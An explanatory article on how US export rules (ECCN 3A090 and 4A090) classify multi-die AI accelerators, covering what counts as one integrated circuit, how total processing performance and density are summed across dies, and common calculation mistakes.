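# How US export rules add up the performance of AI chips made of several dies

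## What the rule measures and how an accelerator is put together

The United States requires exporters to get a government licence before sending the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to certain countries and companies. Which chips need a licence depends mainly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the silicon that does the arithmetic. Both are fairly easy to calculate for a chip made of a single piece of silicon. But many AI chips now have several pieces in one housing, with stacks of memory next to them, so the results depend on which pieces an exporter adds together and which areas it counts.

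### The regulations and their codes

The licence requirement is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS lists controlled items in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code called the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers, and the letter A marks physical goods. An exporter looks for the entry whose technical description fits the product. That entry and the destination determine whether the shipment needs a licence, unless another rule applies because of the customer or the intended use.

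ECCN 3A090 is the entry for advanced computing chips, with paragraphs .a and .b covering processors and paragraph .c covering high-bandwidth memory sold separately. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain a 3A090 chip, so a server's classification depends on the chips inside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created both entries in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), to restrict China's access to computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

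The regulations call chips "integrated circuits", and 3A090 covers many kinds, including graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable logic and custom-built circuits. A processor of this kind whose main purpose is AI arithmetic is commonly called an "accelerator".

US rules also apply to many chips that never pass through the United States. Under the EAR's foreign direct product rules, certain goods made abroad with US software or equipment are subject to the regulations, so they can cover an accelerator made in a Taiwanese factory. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a country.

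### An accelerator with two compute dies

An imaginary accelerator has a processor made of two pieces of silicon. Manufacture starts at a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds many copies of the same circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Engineers also call a die a chiplet if it is designed to work alongside others.

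Chipmakers use two dies partly because standard lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern, can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, which normally limits the size of a single die. Smaller dies also waste less silicon, since a defect usually spoils only the die it falls on.

After the dies are made, either the foundry or an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) packages them. The packager places the two compute dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can hold. The interposer usually has no transistors. Its wires let the two dies exchange data fast enough that software can, in some designs, treat them as one processor.

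Several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the compute dies on the same interposer. Each stack consists of memory dies, usually on top of a base die that handles the traffic to and from the processor. The interposer rests on a substrate, which has contacts on its underside for the circuit board. Together, these parts form the package, which a buyer would normally call the chip. Our imaginary accelerator is therefore one package with two compute dies and, counting every layer of memory, perhaps several dozen dies in all.

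The density calculation counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors. "Logic" here means circuits that process data, as opposed to memory. A transistor is a switch in which an electrode, the gate, controls the current through a channel. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate covers it from above. In a non-planar transistor, the channel rises above the surface, so the gate can surround it on three sides (a FinFET) or all four (gate-all-around). This gives better control over very small switches, and foundries generally use non-planar designs for logic at about 16 nanometres and below. In the imaginary accelerator, the counted area certainly includes the two compute dies.

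### The thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted the whole of 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (February 2025). TPP is, in short, the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4800.

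That figure is the main threshold. Paragraph .a covers every chip with a TPP of at least 4800, whatever its density, and chips with a TPP of at least 1600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph .b covers a band below this and also has two alternative tests. The table shows where each combination of TPP and density falls for a chip designed or marketed for data centres.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to under 3.2 | Density 3.2 to under 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
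|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1600 to under 2400 | Free | Free | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2400 to under 4800 | Free | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

"Free" means outside 3A090.a and .b. Such a chip may still need a licence under another entry, or because of who the customer is.

Below a TPP of 1600, density does not matter. Between 1600 and 4800, a chip avoids the controls only if its performance is spread over enough silicon. At a TPP of 2000, for example, it needs more than 625 square millimetres of counted area to keep its density under 3.2. At 4800 or above, a chip is controlled regardless of its area.

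Suppose each compute die in the imaginary accelerator has a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 250 square millimetres. One die alone has a density of 6, which is high, but it belongs in the top row of the table and is not controlled. Together, the two dies have a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres. Their density is still 6, because performance and area have both doubled, but the pair falls under 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph. The classification therefore depends on whether the exporter counts one die or two.

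The paragraphs differ mostly in procedure. A data-centre chip in 3A090.a generally needs a full licence wherever the requirement applies, while one in 3A090.b can qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). As BIS set it up in 2023, NAC requires exporters shipping to China to notify the agency, which then has 25 calendar days to review the notice and can refuse it.

### The exemption for chips outside data centres

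Note 2 to 3A090 excludes a chip from both paragraphs if its TPP is below 4800 and its maker has neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. So a gaming processor with a TPP of 4000 and a density of 8 is outside the entry, while a data-centre product with identical figures is in 3A090.a. Under Note 4, a chip that Note 2 excludes does not bring a computer containing it into 4A090 either.

The phrase "designed or marketed" leaves some room for argument. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 100 chips after the 2023 revision. It expected BIS and company lawyers to consider evidence from the hardware, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections that only a data centre would need, and from the maker's public material, including datasheets and press releases.

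BIS wrote Note 2 to keep the entry from covering more and more consumer chips as they improved. The note only partly succeeds, because its 4800 limit is fixed and gaming chips keep getting faster. A gaming chip that reaches 4800 falls under 3A090.a, though exporters can use NAC for it. CSET gave Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, as an example of a product that already needed this procedure for export to China in 2023.

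### How the 2022 test became the 2023 test

The original test of October 2022 controlled a chip only if it reached both a processing score of 4800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and a rate of data transfer to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. It had no density figure. The test included the transfer rate because training a large AI model takes many chips working together, and slow links between them delay the whole group.

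The 2022 entry covered only chips that met two conditions, so designers could stay outside it by missing either one. Nvidia legally kept its China-specific chips under the limit on transfer speed. BIS concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted ones, and it rewrote the entry in October 2023. The new version dropped the transfer speed condition, so a TPP of 4800 was enough by itself for a chip to be covered, and it added a density test for chips below that level.

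According to the preamble to the new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), the density figure prevents buyers from getting around the controls by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would be equally powerful in combination. In CSET's reading, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1600, but a plain threshold at that level would also have caught discontinued data-centre products and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates newer designs from older ones, since a more advanced manufacturing process generally fits more performance into each square millimetre, and the data-centre criterion excludes the gaming chips.

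Even with the density figure, the rule still measures chips in separate packages individually, but a modern chip must now have a lower total performance to avoid the controls. With 4800 as the only threshold, a buyer could exceed that total with two chips of 2500 each. If the chips are dense, the buyer now needs at least four, each just under 1600. This makes the workaround more expensive and less convenient, since more of the work has to cross the links between chips, but it remains possible.

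In the 2023 revision, BIS also addressed commenters' complaint that the original technical notes, the definitions that accompany the entry, allowed more than one way to calculate the processing score. It revised all five notes and replaced the old measure with TPP.

Those definitions appear to have stayed the same since. The February 2025 text matches CSET's description of the 2023 notes on the main points: the highest score across the number formats a chip supports, and the area of all non-planar logic dies. BIS has added other material, including paragraph .c on memory and presumptions for foundries and packagers, and the definitions of TPP and density now appear under "Technical Note 2". In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed the entry again, but only to move a deadline in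 the presumptions. A larger rule in November 2026 amends the part of the EAR that contains the control list. Its summary mentions further changes to the presumptions but none to either formula. Exporters should still check the consolidated text before relying on the 2025 wording.

### Where a licence is needed now

The destinations have changed more often than the thresholds. The 2022 rule applied to China, and BIS soon added Macau. In 2023 the agency extended the requirement to three of its country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran). It left out countries, such as Israel and Cyprus, that also belong to certain groups of friendly countries. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule made the requirement for 3A090.a worldwide, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

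The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". It formally withdraws the worldwide requirement. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule restores the requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Shipments to those five countries need no licence under the new provision if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. BIS added the five to a paragraph that covered only 3A090.a in the 2025 text, so exporters of 3A090.b chips need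 to check whether the addition applies to them.

A licence is also required, whatever the destination, when the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany is one such recipient.

The November rule adds a control on data centres that rent out computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that such remote access was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It takes 2,500 chips at the 4800 threshold to reach that total. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies,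 are exempt.

Exporters can sometimes get a licence for chips that require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse applications to send the strongest chips to China and Macau. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips exported from the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within those limits. The conditions include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold to US customers. Under the January rule, chips above either limit still face a presumption of denial, and so does any chip that reaches China from a third country.

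## Deciding what counts as one integrated circuit

Before calculating a TPP, an exporter has to decide what counts as one integrated circuit. ECCN 3A090 applies to "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units", and its thresholds apply to each integrated circuit separately. 3A090.a covers the imaginary accelerator if "integrated circuit" means the whole package, but the accelerator would be outside the entry if the term meant a single die.

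### What the EAR call an integrated circuit

Engineers use "chip" for both a bare die and a finished package. The EAR are more precise, but they define each type of integrated circuit separately and give no general definition. Note 1 to 3A090 refers exporters to examples in the Note to 3A001.a, an older entry for circuits such as radiation-hardened chips and fast signal converters. Those examples are monolithic, hybrid, multichip, film type, optical and three-dimensional integrated circuits, and monolithic circuits for microwave signals.

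Part 772 of the EAR defines these types. The definitions are easy to miss because 3A090 prints "integrated circuits" without the double quotation marks that normally flag a defined term. The introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* warns that part 772 may still define a term that appears without the marks, and advises exporters to learn the defined terms. Four of the types matter for AI accelerators.

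| Type | Definition, in short | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Circuit elements formed in or on a single piece of semiconductor and indivisibly associated | A processor die |
| Multichip | Two or more monolithic integrated circuits bonded to a common substrate | Two compute dies on an interposer |
| Three-dimensional | Dies or active layers integrated together, with connections running right through a die, layer, interposer or substrate | A stack of high-bandwidth memory |
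| Hybrid | Circuits, or circuits and other components, joined by chipmaking methods, with at least one part unencapsulated; replaceable as a unit and not normally capable of being disassembled | A bare die and separate components sealed in one housing |

"Substrate" here means any sheet of base material, with or without wiring, that can carry circuits or components on or inside it. This is broader than its meaning in packaging, and includes both an interposer and the layer underneath it that connects the package to the circuit board.

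### Why several dies make one circuit

Each of the accelerator's two compute dies is a monolithic integrated circuit. The packager bonds both to the same interposer, forming a multichip integrated circuit. If vertical connections run through the silicon, the package may also meet the definition of a three-dimensional integrated circuit. The exporter does not have to choose between these labels, because each describes an integrated circuit and 3A090 applies to all of them in the same way.

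Under these definitions, a two-die package is one integrated circuit that contains two others. An exporter who wants a lower performance figure might therefore try to classify the inner circuits separately, citing the definition of a monolithic integrated circuit. As quoted by The IT Law Wiki, that definition describes a single semiconducting piece as "a so-called 'chip'".

The rest of the entry makes it hard to defend reading "integrated circuit" as a single die. The exporter ships the package, so the package is the item to classify. TPP is a sum over all the processing units on the integrated circuit. The density calculation uses the area of all its non-planar logic dies, which would make little sense if an integrated circuit could have only one die.

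The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses "integrated circuit" for whole packages elsewhere. Its *Definitions of Terms* explains how to measure the memory density of an integrated circuit for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer. The circuit may be a "monolithic die, package, or stack", and for a stack inside a package the exporter uses the area of the package. This passage serves other parts of the regulations, so it does not decide what the term means in 3A090, but it would be odd for BIS to apply the term to a memory package and not to a processor package.

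Industry usage is similar. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Integrated circuits* (2018) calls a vertical stack of dies a multichip integrated circuit. The standard has no force in US export law.

The choice of unit can change a product's classification. AMD rates its MI250X data-centre accelerator, which has two compute dies in one package, at 383 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives the package a TPP of 383 × 16 = 6,128, well inside 3A090.a. Counted alone, each die would have a TPP of 3,064 and an area of a little over 700 square millimetres. Its density would be about 4.2, which would put it in the less strict 3A090.b. The MI250X appears to software as two separate processors, but this doesn't affect its classification because none of the definitions depends on how a chip appears to a program.

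### Boards and computers

Above the package level, an exporter checks each package separately instead of adding up their performance. A computer, assembly or component falls under ECCN 4A090.a if at least one chip inside it reaches the 3A090.a limits (the entry's wording is "any of which"), and 4A090.b applies the same test for 3A090.b. A single package that meets or exceeds the limits therefore brings in the whole server. If every package is under the limits, their combined performance is irrelevant.

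The phrase "any of which" dates from the first version of the controls. BIS also used it in a parallel entry for less powerful equipment, 4A994.l, which covers computers and assemblies containing circuits "any of which" exceeds the lower limit in 3A991.p. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the original rule, items in 4A994.l are subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which are much lighter. A board that 4A090 does not cover may well fall under 4A994.l.

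An exporter has to be able to tell a board from a package, and on a very literal reading of the rules the difference is not obvious. A circuit board is a sheet of base material that carries circuits, so it seems to be a "substrate", and solder is a kind of bond. Someone could argue that a board full of processors is a single multichip integrated circuit, with a TPP equal to the sum of the TPPs of everything on it.

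The best answer to this argument is the definition of an electronic assembly, which covers components, including integrated circuits, that are connected to perform a function, replaceable as a unit and "normally capable of being disassembled". The hybrid definition requires the opposite of that last condition. A repair shop with the right equipment can replace a faulty package on a board, but nobody routinely replaces a compute die on its interposer. The multichip definition does not mention disassembly, so this answer relies on reading the definitions together. Otherwise, almost any board would be an integrated circuit, and 4A090's separate test for assemblies would cover little. The introduction to the IEC standard similarly describes integration in a multichip circuit as significantly different from integration on a printed circuit board.

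The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed the package-by-package approach in its 2023 rule, in a reply headed Topic 19. A commenter had complained that 4A090 and the older entry 4A003 seemed to set inconsistent limits for the same computers. BIS replied that 4A090, like 3A090, depends on "the performance of a single chip", whereas the formula in 4A003 adds together the performance of several. "Chip" is ambiguous here, because the monolithic definition uses it for one piece of silicon. But the commenter was asking about computers, and BIS was contrasting one processor with many. Nothing in the reply suggests that BIS meant to split a package into its dies.

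### The same eight dies in different packages

A manufacturer could put eight compute dies like those in the imaginary accelerator on one board for a data-centre server. Each die has a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 250 square millimetres. Their combined TPP is 12,000 and their density is 6, however the manufacturer packages them.

| Packages on the board | Dies in each | TPP of each package | Each package | The board |
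|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1,500 | Free | Outside 4A090 |
| 4 | 2 | 3,000 | 3A090.a | 4A090.a |
| 2 | 4 | 6,000 | 3A090.a | 4A090.a |
| 1 | 8 | 12,000 | 3A090.a | 4A090.a |

With eight separate packages, each chip is below 1,600, so density does not matter and the board stays out of 4A090. Packaging the dies in pairs is enough to bring all the packages and the board under the controls. Larger dies would lead to a less strict classification only for the pairs. At 500 square millimetres per die, the density falls to 3 and the four packages move to 3A090.b. The packages with four or eight dies exceed 4,800 and remain in 3A090.a at any density.

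Treating the first board differently makes some engineering sense. The finer wiring inside a package can usually carry more data for less energy, so eight dies in one package should work together better than eight in separate packages, though how much better depends on the design. Since BIS dropped the transfer-speed condition in 2023, the classification has not depended on how good the connections between packages are.

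The manufacturer can also lose the benefit by changing a single component. Suppose it replaces one of the eight small packages with a processor of TPP 5,000. The board now contains one circuit that meets the 3A090.a limit, so the whole board falls under 4A090.a, including the seven packages that the exporter could have shipped freely on their own.

### Why one controlled chip is enough

A commenter objected to this outcome in the replies BIS published under Topic 25. The commenter called 4A090 a "see through" rule, meaning one that applies to a finished product because of the parts inside it, as the State Department's arms export regulations do. The commenter argued that the rule would be too broad for a civilian product that happened to include one controlled chip, and proposed excluding such products unless someone had installed the chip to evade the licence requirement. The commenter relied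 on an existing interpretation of the EAR about parts physically incorporated into equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security refused to drop the rule because, without it, a buyer could get controlled chips by ordering them inside a computer. The bureau also rejected the label. In its view, the computer still has its own classification, 4A090, and adding the chip changes the computer's technical characteristics, much as the choice of central processor affects the performance figure for an ordinary computer.

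An exporter has to ask what kind of product it is exporting before looking at the chips inside. BIS explained under Topic 26 that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers. It gave network security and DNA sequencing appliances as examples of equipment it does not classify in Category 4. The exporter should first classify the product as if it did not contain the controlled chip. If the product then falls under a Category 4 entry, 4A090 probably applies.

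Routers and switches are also outside 4A090 because they are telecommunications equipment, as BIS said under Topic 20. But Category 5 Part 2, which deals with encryption, can include general-purpose computing equipment. To cover controlled chips in products classified elsewhere, the 2023 rule added paragraphs ending in .z to nine entries. A computer with encryption functions can therefore fall outside 4A090 and still need a licence under a .z paragraph.

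### How the older computer entry adds processors together

The measure that confused the commenter in Topic 19 is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as an adjusted peak rate at which a digital computer performs additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientific simulations often need numbers this long, but AI models mostly use shorter ones, so an excellent AI accelerator can have a low APP.

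The formula is a weighted sum over the processors in the machine:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of 64-bit operations a second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which are designed to work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The calculation multiplies R by W for each processor and adds the results, giving a total in weighted teraflops (WT). The total includes processors that run simultaneously and share memory, but excludes machines connected only by a network.

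Entry 4A003.b covers computers whose APP exceeds a limit, which the commenter gave as 29 WT, soon to rise to 70. Suppose a computer has eight packages sharing memory, each performing 30 trillion 64-bit operations a second with a weight of 0.3. Each package contributes 9 WT, so the computer has an APP of 72 WT, which is over the 70 WT limit even though each package alone is far below it. Under 4A090, whether the same computer is controlled depends only on its strongest package.

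A computer can exceed both limits. For these machines, the 2023 rule added paragraph 4A003.z, so an exporter who has classified a server under 4A003 because of its total performance must still check each chip against the 3A090 limits. (A neighbouring paragraph, 4A003.c, extends the APP test to assemblies that combine processors.)

### Harder cases

Server makers often buy accelerators as modules, small boards that plug into a larger one. A module with two packages, each with a TPP of 1,500, is an electronic assembly containing two circuits under the limit. It stays outside 4A090 even if the maker sells it as one accelerator and advertises a combined figure. The exporter needs figures for each package, but the module's datasheet may give only the total. The rule's wording seems clear enough here that most exporters would not need to ask BIS.

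Cerebras, a US chip company, makes a wafer-sized processor of 46,225 square millimetres, about 54 times the area that a standard lithography machine can expose at once. The foundry prints the pattern section by section, as usual, but adds wiring across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. The sections stay together as one piece of silicon and work as one circuit, so the processor is a monolithic integrated circuit, and the exporter adds up the performance of every processing unit on it.

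The training tile for Tesla's Dojo computer, by contrast, had 25 separately cut dies mounted together on a carrier about the size of a wafer. If the carrier counts as a common substrate, as it seems to, the tile is a multichip integrated circuit and the performance of all 25 dies is added together. Neither product is an ordinary uncut wafer, whose dies the manufacturer intends to separate.

**Dies or packages joined by a bridge.** "Bridge" can mean two things. Inside a package, it may be a sliver of silicon under the edges of two neighbouring dies, with fine wiring that connects them. The dies still sit on a common substrate, so the package is one circuit. In a server, a bridge may be a removable connector between two accelerator cards. Each card has its own packages, and the exporter counts each package separately.

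The definitions do not settle one design that falls between these cases. A manufacturer could finish and test two packages, then permanently attach both to a small silicon carrier with wiring nearly as fine as an interposer's. Each package has its own substrate, which suggests two circuits, but they share a carrier and nobody would normally separate them, which suggests one. The hybrid definition requires at least one unencapsulated part. If both packages are encapsulated, the answer might depend on whether the carrier counts as an unencapsulated device.

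If two packages each had a TPP of 1,500 and a density of 6, they would be uncontrolled if counted separately but fall under 3A090.a if counted together. An exporter with a product like this should ask BIS for a formal classification. The request would need to explain what the packages share, how the manufacturer joins them and whether anyone could replace one without destroying the other. Until BIS answers, it is safer to add their TPPs together.

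**Packages joined by optics.** Light can carry data between chips over longer distances than copper wiring at the same speed. Some designs put the optical transmitter inside the processor's package and run fibre to another package. The EAR's definition of an optical integrated circuit covers circuits with parts that emit, detect or otherwise handle light, so a processor with a built-in transmitter is still an integrated circuit. Nothing in that definition makes two such processors one circuit when they are connected by fibre. Because they have separate substrates and a detachable link, the natural reading is that they are two circuits, however fast the connection.

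The answer changes if the optical wiring is in an interposer. Bare dies bonded to one optical interposer share a substrate, as they would on an electrical one, so the exporter adds their performance together. Sealed packages on a large optical carrier raise the same uncertainty as packages on a silicon carrier and would also justify a request to BIS.

### Rules that do add across chips

BIS has written limits for whole installations elsewhere in the EAR, so the wording of 4A090 is hard to read as an oversight. Because of those limits, a board outside 4A090 can still need a licence.

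One such limit is in the supercomputer rule. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a collective capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. Exporters need a licence for certain chips and computers that they know are for a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security widened this scope from China and Macau in 2023. The requirement covers less powerful equipment, including items in 3A991 and 4A994, so the board with eight small packages could need a licence because of the machine it is going into, even though each package is not controlled under 3A090.

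The November 2026 limit of 12,000,000 TPP on remote access by companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country is also a total. It applies across "linked data centers" as well, so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing the equipment between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each supply 7,000,000 TPP to such companies exceed the limit if they are linked, because their total is 14,000,000, but not if they are unlinked. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS could add them together, and to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

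This control can also apply after delivery. A data centre that at first serves other customers may need a licence if it later provides access above the limit to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Covered US-origin chips also remain subject to the control when they are part of a foreign-made product. Morrison Foerster calls this effectively a "see-through" provision, a description that BIS rejected for 4A090.

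The remote-access control applies only to shipments of items in 3A090 (apart from separately sold memory), 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs, so a high combined TPP does not extend it to chips outside those entries. For example, a data centre with 1,001 of the eight-package boards and no other accelerators would have a combined TPP of 12,012,000, but shipping those boards would not trigger this particular control because no package on them meets a 3A090 limit.

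BIS has also used totals to limit quantities. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have given many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated this to roughly 50,000 high-end processors, or about 15,800 TPP each. The January 2026 cap on sales to China and Macau is a similar limit. The Federal Register text expresses it in shipments of the product, while ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes it in aggregate TPP. The two methods give the same ratio for a single chip model but can give different ratios for a mix of models.

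Under the August 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, licence applicants also add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in each export item and report the total. A server with eight packages of TPP 12,000 each falls under 4A090.a because one such package is enough, but the applicant reports 96,000. The same document requires an APP figure for Category 4 computers, so an application for one server may include two different sums.

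It is less certain that the aggregate TPP requirement still applies. The paragraph refers to per-country TPP allocations, which were the AI Diffusion Rule's quota system. The November rule removed most of that system. The Bureau of Industry and Security also listed part 748, which contains the application requirements, among the parts the November rule amends. Applicants should check the current version of Supplement No. 2 to part 748 before they file.

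## Adding up processing performance across dies

Once an exporter has settled that the package is one integrated circuit, it can calculate the circuit's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the method in 2023 in Technical Notes 1 to 3 of ECCN 3A090, now grouped under Technical Note 2. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the circuit

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. One such computation, D = A × B + C, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Neural networks use this computation constantly. To get the output of one artificial neuron, a chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total.

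The 2022 notes counted "operations" without defining them. Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that industry had no consistent definition either, and one asked whether the notes' mention of bitwise operations covered every kind of data processing. The current count is much narrower, so a Bitcoin-mining chip, which performs enormous numbers of bitwise operations but hardly any multiplication, has a TPP close to zero. BIS considered publishing a practitioner's guide to the calculation but decided to simplify the text of the entry instead, so exporters with an unusual chip have only a few short notes to work from.

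### The calculation, step by step

Suppose each compute die in the imaginary accelerator has 32 cores, and each core can do 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. The clock runs at 1.43 billion cycles a second.

1. List the processing units. There are 32 cores on each of two dies.
2. Find the peak multiply-accumulate rate. For one die it is 32 × 1,024 × 1.43 billion, or about 46.9 trillion a second, so MacTOPS is 46.9.
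3. Multiply by 2. This gives about 93.7 trillion operations a second.
4. Multiply by the bit length, 16. The die has a TPP of about 1,500.
5. Add the units together. Two dies give 3,000.

In the notes, the last step is TPP₁ + TPP₂ + … + TPPₙ, where n is the number of processing units. The total is the same whether the exporter treats each core or each die as a unit. Most exporters can skip the early steps and just multiply the datasheet's rate by the bit length, since that rate normally covers the whole package and already includes the factor of 2.

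Under the reading of the EAR set out above, an exporter adds up TPP only across dies in the same package. CSET concluded in a 2023 analysis that an exporter calculates TPP at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, because a board can count as the common substrate of a multichip integrated circuit. On that view, the board with eight separate packages of TPP 1,500 has a TPP of 12,000 and needs a licence. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, and with the "any of which" wording of 4A090. But CSET's analysts are careful, so an exporter whose licence requirement depends on this point has good reason to get an answer from BIS in writing.

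### Choosing the figures

The factor of 2 comes from chipmakers' convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the convention so that 2 × MacTOPS would match the figure on a chip's datasheet, which may be given in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or, for floating-point numbers, in teraflops.

**The bit length.** A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. Multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. In BIS's own example, a chip reaches the 4800 threshold with 600 trillion integer operations a second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion floating-point operations at 16 bits:

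600 × 8 = 4,800 and 300 × 16 = 4,800

The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, A and B. The length of C, the running total, does not count, although chips often store it in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Using inputs of different lengths can therefore raise a chip's TPP. A chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second when both inputs have 16 bits has a TPP of 3,200. If it runs twice as fast when one input has only 4 bits, the exporter still multiplies by 16, and the TPP becomes 6,400.

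MacTOPS is the highest rate theoretically possible. It doesn't account for time the chip spends waiting for data, so real programs nearly always run slower. The calculation must also use the maximum clock speed. If the imaginary compute die can run at 1.6 billion cycles a second, even briefly, its TPP rises from 1,500 to about 1,680. That is over the 1,600 threshold, and because the die also has a high performance density, it would fall under 3A090.a by itself.

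Under the notes, the rate "is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its published material. (The 2023 text has "in annual or brochure", where "annual" is apparently a slip for "manual".) An exporter who did not design the chip therefore does not have to derive the rate. The assumption probably does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly publishes a low figure, because the rate is still defined as the theoretical maximum. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also compare the published figure with that maximum. Since April 2024 it has required companies using the NAC licence exception to state the chip's TPP and density in their notification and attach a datasheet or similar document.

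Most accelerators support several number formats. The exporter calculates the total processing performance (TPP) for each format and compares the highest with the thresholds. Otherwise, a designer could add a very fast 4-bit mode, which many AI models can now use, but classify the chip by its slower 16-bit mode.

The notes require the rate for dense matrices, where the chip does every multiplication. Some chips can skip part of the work on sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, when the zeros follow a set pattern. Their makers advertise this higher rate, which is often exactly double the dense rate. Using the dense rate makes chips with and without the feature comparable, and few AI developers get the full sparse speed in practice.

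### Common mistakes

Nvidia's H200 is a convenient test case because it has one large compute die. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from the data-centre services company Introl, calculates a TPP of 15,832 from the chip's dense 16-bit rate of 989.5 teraflops. The table shows how that figure changes when an exporter makes one of several easy mistakes.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
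| Correct | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 |
| Uses the sparse rate | 1,979 × 16 | 31,664 |
| Doubles a rate that already includes the 2 | 2 × 989.5 × 16 | 31,664 |
| Uses the 32 bits of the running total | 989.5 × 32 | 31,664 |
| Adds the 8-bit and 16-bit scores | 15,832 + 15,832 | 31,664 |
| Leaves out the 2 | 494.75 × 16 | 7,916 |
| Uses the rate of an eight-chip server | 7,916 × 16 | 126,656 |

Four of the errors double the correct result, so an exporter who gets that answer has to go back to the datasheet to find the cause. A sparse rate usually carries a footnote. A total higher than the score in any single format means that the exporter has added formats together. An exporter who used the length of the running total can find the mistake by repeating the calculation in a second format. The H200's dense 8-bit rate is 1,979, so the correct method gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, the same as for the 16-bit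 format, while multiplying by the running total's 32 bits gives 63,328. Doubling twice produces 31,664 in both formats, so the exporter can catch it only by checking whether the rate already includes the 2, as figures in TOPS or teraflops normally do. The chip's sparse 16-bit rate is also 1,979, so it is easy to copy the number from the wrong row.

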